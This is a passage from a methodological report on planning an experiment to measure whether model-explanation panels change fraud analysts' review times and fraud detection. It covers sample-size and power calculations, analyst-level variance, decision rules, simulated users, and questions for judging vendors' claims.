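where $n$ is the number of cases per arm, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of review times, and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The significance level $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false positive. The power, $1-\beta$, is the chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ if it exists. For 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With a standard deviation of 50 seconds and a difference of 5 seconds,

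$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 50^2}{5^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 1,570 |
| Two comparisons, each tested at 2.5 percent | 1,900 |
| 90 percent power | 2,100 |
| Difference of 2.5 seconds | 6,280 |
| Standard deviation of 100 seconds | 6,280 |
| 600-second penalty on the 3.2 percent of cases that analysts escalate | 8,600 |

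The last row is a strong reason to leave the escalation penalty out of the main test. The penalty alone has a standard deviation of about 106 seconds, twice that of the review times in the example. The company can still use the escalation rates to add senior analysts' time afterwards.

Planning around the saving advertised in a vendor's brochure would be a mistake. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper limits, because significant results are more likely to be published, and small studies tend to reach significance when they overestimate the effect. For an advertised saving of 15 seconds, 175 cases per arm would seem to be enough, but a study of that size would have only a 15 percent chance of detecting a 5-second saving.

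The company can use its own review logs to get the standard deviation and to check whether skewed review times make the calculation inaccurate. For the check, an analyst would split the logged times at random into two groups, add 5 seconds to every time in one group, run the planned test, and repeat this several thousand times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

Researchers who time simpler decisions report similar numbers. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 words each. In one of their datasets, the effect was 16 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 182 milliseconds, a ratio of 0.09. Here the effect is 5 seconds and the standard deviation is 50 seconds, a ratio of 0.10.

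### What the 2024 study could detect

Amarasinghe and colleagues report that, with 500 cases per arm, their experiment had almost 70 percent power to detect the slowdown with explanations, 90 percent to detect the score's effect, and about 50 percent to detect weaker contrasts, such as TreeSHAP against random lists. They conclude that readers can be sufficiently confident in the main results.

However, they calculated power from the differences they had observed. Naqvi and colleagues point out that this adds no information beyond the p-value. The three explanation methods together differed from the score alone with p = 0.03, and at a 10 percent significance threshold that p-value corresponds to a power of about 70 percent, whatever the size of the study.

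The study's published results imply a standard deviation of about 100 seconds, mostly because of the escalation penalty. With that much variation, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 16-second difference but only a 20 percent chance of detecting a 5-second one.

Differences smaller than about 10 seconds could not reach significance in the study. If explanations added 5 seconds, any significant estimate of the slowdown would have been at least twice the true value. The published slowdowns of 14 and 16 seconds may therefore be too large, even if explanations do slow reviewers down.

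### Why more cases can't replace more analysts

The formula gives the same answer whether the 1,570 cases per arm come from three analysts or thirty, because it assumes that the panel affects every analyst equally. An equal effect is unlikely, since the three analysts interviewed in 2024 used the explanations very differently.

Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation of the panel's effect between analysts, and $k$ the number of analysts. The standard error of the average effect is then

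$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Reviewing more cases shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_A$ is 5 seconds. If the panel saved 5 seconds on average, about one analyst in six would still be slower with it. The first term alone gives a standard error of $5/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9 seconds, with three analysts and 0.9 seconds with thirty.

This table shows how many cases the t-test on analysts' differences would need for 80 percent power to detect an average effect of 5 seconds:

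| Analysts | Smallest possible standard error | Cases per arm | Cases per analyst on each screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 s | No number is enough | – |
| 12 | 1.4 s | 9,000 | 750 |
| 20 | 1.1 s | 3,100 | 155 |
| 30 | 0.9 s | 2,330 | 78 |
| 60 | 0.6 s | 1,880 | 31 |

With three analysts, even unlimited cases would give only an 18 percent chance of detecting the effect. An 80 percent chance requires at least ten analysts. Brysbaert and Stevens describe the same limit in psychology experiments, where the required number of items rises to infinity if there are too few participants.

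The 5-second value for $\sigma_A$ is a guess. The 3,735 reviews released with the 2026 fraud study could provide a better estimate, at least for that study's simpler cases and mostly non-professional participants.

Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, tested the trade-off between the number of people and the number of trials per person by drawing small virtual experiments from eight large datasets of real reaction times. In one comparison, with 200 responses per condition, experiments with ten people giving 20 responses each detected the effect 11.5 percent of the time, while those with twenty people giving 10 responses each detected it 57.8 percent of the time. Testing many people with few trials gave more power for 14 of the 19 effects Miller examined, and testing few people with many trials gave more power for only one.

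Part of the reason is that some effects shrank with practice, so short sessions measured them at their largest. One fell by about half over 100 trials. Another effect was barely present in the first two trials and took 10 to 20 trials to develop fully. The company wants to know the panel's effect on everyday work, so it shouldn't gain statistical power by measuring an effect that will soon fade. A longer warm-up is worth the extra cases if the logs show that analysts are still adjusting.

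Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their ideal experiment as one with many analysts, each randomly assigned to a single arm. This would let people settle into one screen and would prevent knowledge from carrying over, but it is very expensive. Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample size in such designs by

$$1 + (m-1) \times ICC$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per analyst and $ICC$, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in review times that comes from differences between analysts. If each analyst reviews 100 cases and the correlation is 0.10, the multiplier is 10.9. The 1,570 cases become about 17,100 per arm, which takes 171 analysts per arm. Showing both screens to every analyst avoids most of this cost.

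A small team can still run a useful test. If a company has only three analysts and only wants to know about them, it can test all three, so differences between them no longer add uncertainty. About 520 cases per analyst on each screen would then be enough. The result might not hold for the next analyst it hires or for another company.

The small number of analysts therefore limits readers of the 2021 and 2024 studies more than it limited the merchant. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveyed 121 studies of explanations, which had between 3 and 680 participants and an average of 95. The two fraud studies, with three analysts, are at the bottom of that range.

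### Checking for missed fraud

The test for missed fraud needs its own sample size. Detecting a drop from 49 to 39 percent of fraud caught, about the size of the 2024 gap, takes 383 fraudulent cases per arm for 80 percent power, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If 15 percent of cases are fraudulent, each arm needs about 2,560 cases.

Lakens recommends calculating the sample size for every main test and using the largest. The time test needs 2,330 cases per arm and the fraud test 2,560, so the company chooses 90 cases per analyst on each screen, or 2,700 per arm. That raises the power of the time test to about 84 percent. The fraud test's real power will be somewhat lower than calculated, because the calculation ignores differences between analysts.

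Including the warm-up, each analyst reviews 220 cases, which takes less than three hours in total. The company should spread the cases over several days so that one bad afternoon can't dominate anyone's results.

### The decision rule

With 2,700 cases per arm, the 95 percent confidence interval should extend about 3.4 seconds on either side of the estimate. The company agrees in advance on how it will respond to each possible result. Negative numbers mean that the panel saves time.

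| Result | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The interval excludes a saving of 5 seconds or more | −4.4 to +2.4 s | Remove the panel |
| The interval is entirely below zero and allows a saving of 5 seconds or more | −9.4 to −2.6 s | Keep the panel |
| Anything else | −6.4 to +0.4 s | Hide the panel behind a button |

If analysts catch significantly less fraud with the panel, the company removes it regardless of the times.

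The first row requires only that the panel fail to save enough time, even if it doesn't slow anyone down. If the panel's true effect is zero, the experiment has about an 84 percent chance of ruling out a 5-second saving. An ordinary test for a difference would then probably find no significant effect, and the company could keep paying for the panel on the grounds that nobody had shown it to be useless.

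The third row is a compromise, and another company might reasonably choose differently, but it should choose before anyone has a preferred result. It also shouldn't keep adding cases until the interval looks better, unless the plan specifies when it will check the results and adjusts the test for the repeated checks.

### What simulated users can contribute

Chen and Talwalkar suggest running cheaper evaluations before a trial, including some with simulated users, which are machine-learning models that stand in for people. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) built simulated users for the same fraud task as the 2024 experiment.

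Each simulated user was a random forest that learned to predict fraud from what an analyst would see: the transaction, the score and, in three of the four versions, an explanation. It learned from 1,000 transactions, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. They measured its performance by percent dollar regret, where lower is better, and compared this with the analysts' results:

| Information shown | Simulated users | Analysts |
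|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

The analysts' regret with the score alone is slightly higher than the 8.9 percent in the 2024 paper. Martin and colleagues suspect this is because the two teams processed the data differently or excluded different warm-up cases.

No explanation method was significantly better than the score alone for simulated users or analysts. Martin and colleagues regard this match as initial evidence that simulations are worth running before a trial, but the evidence is fairly weak because both tests were imprecise. The 90 percent interval for the simulated user with only the score runs from 4.7 to 12.7 percent, so a substantial improvement could have gone unnoticed. A simulation that never detected an improvement would have matched the analysts just as well. On individual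 transactions, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

The simulations provide no evidence about review time because they use a random forest in place of a human reviewer. An explanation could slow a person down by making them scroll down a page, double-check a value or wonder why a feature is on the list.

They did suggest that analysts might save time if they saw only the score and explanation, without the rest of the transaction. Removing the transaction raised the simulated users' regret only from 7.1 to 7.2 percent with TreeInterpreter and from 8.1 to 9.7 percent with TreeSHAP. With LIME, regret rose significantly, from 10.3 to 15.2 percent. An explanation with six features must be quicker to read than a full page, but Martin and colleagues did not time anyone using such a screen.

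Analysts might not accept it either. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the importance of the features in the explanations at about 2.1 on average for fraudulent transactions and 1.2 for legitimate ones. They explained that when a transaction is legitimate, all its features matter about equally, which makes it hard to justify showing only six.

A language model could play an analyst in more detail, and a researcher could ask it how long a review would take. But *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on users simulated by language models are really observational studies. In an experiment with people, adding a panel to the screen doesn't change who is sitting in front of it. A language model makes up its analyst from the prompt, so adding an explanation to the prompt might also make that analyst more careful or experienced, and any difference in the answers could come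 from that change.

### Judging a claim of faster review

A company that can't run its own experiment has to rely on other people's. Most research on explanations won't help because it includes no tests on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found only 128 papers that tested their claims this way, or 0.7 percent of those it examined. Many of those tests only asked participants whether they found something explainable, or compared an explanation with an obviously bad one.

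These questions are useful for checking a published result or a vendor's figure:

1. Did anyone time the reviews, or only ask analysts whether they felt faster?
2. Did the comparison group see the model's score?
3. What started and stopped the clock, and do the times include any penalties?
4. Did the order of the screens vary?
5. How many analysts took part, and do they do this work for a living? Ask for each analyst's result as well as the average.
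6. How wide is the confidence interval, in seconds? A saving of "up to 40 percent" may be the best result from one person.
7. Did the researchers choose the main comparison and the rules for long reviews before seeing the data?
8. What happened to missed fraud, wrongly rejected customers and escalations?
9. Were the cases as hard as the buyer's, and was the model as uncertain about them?
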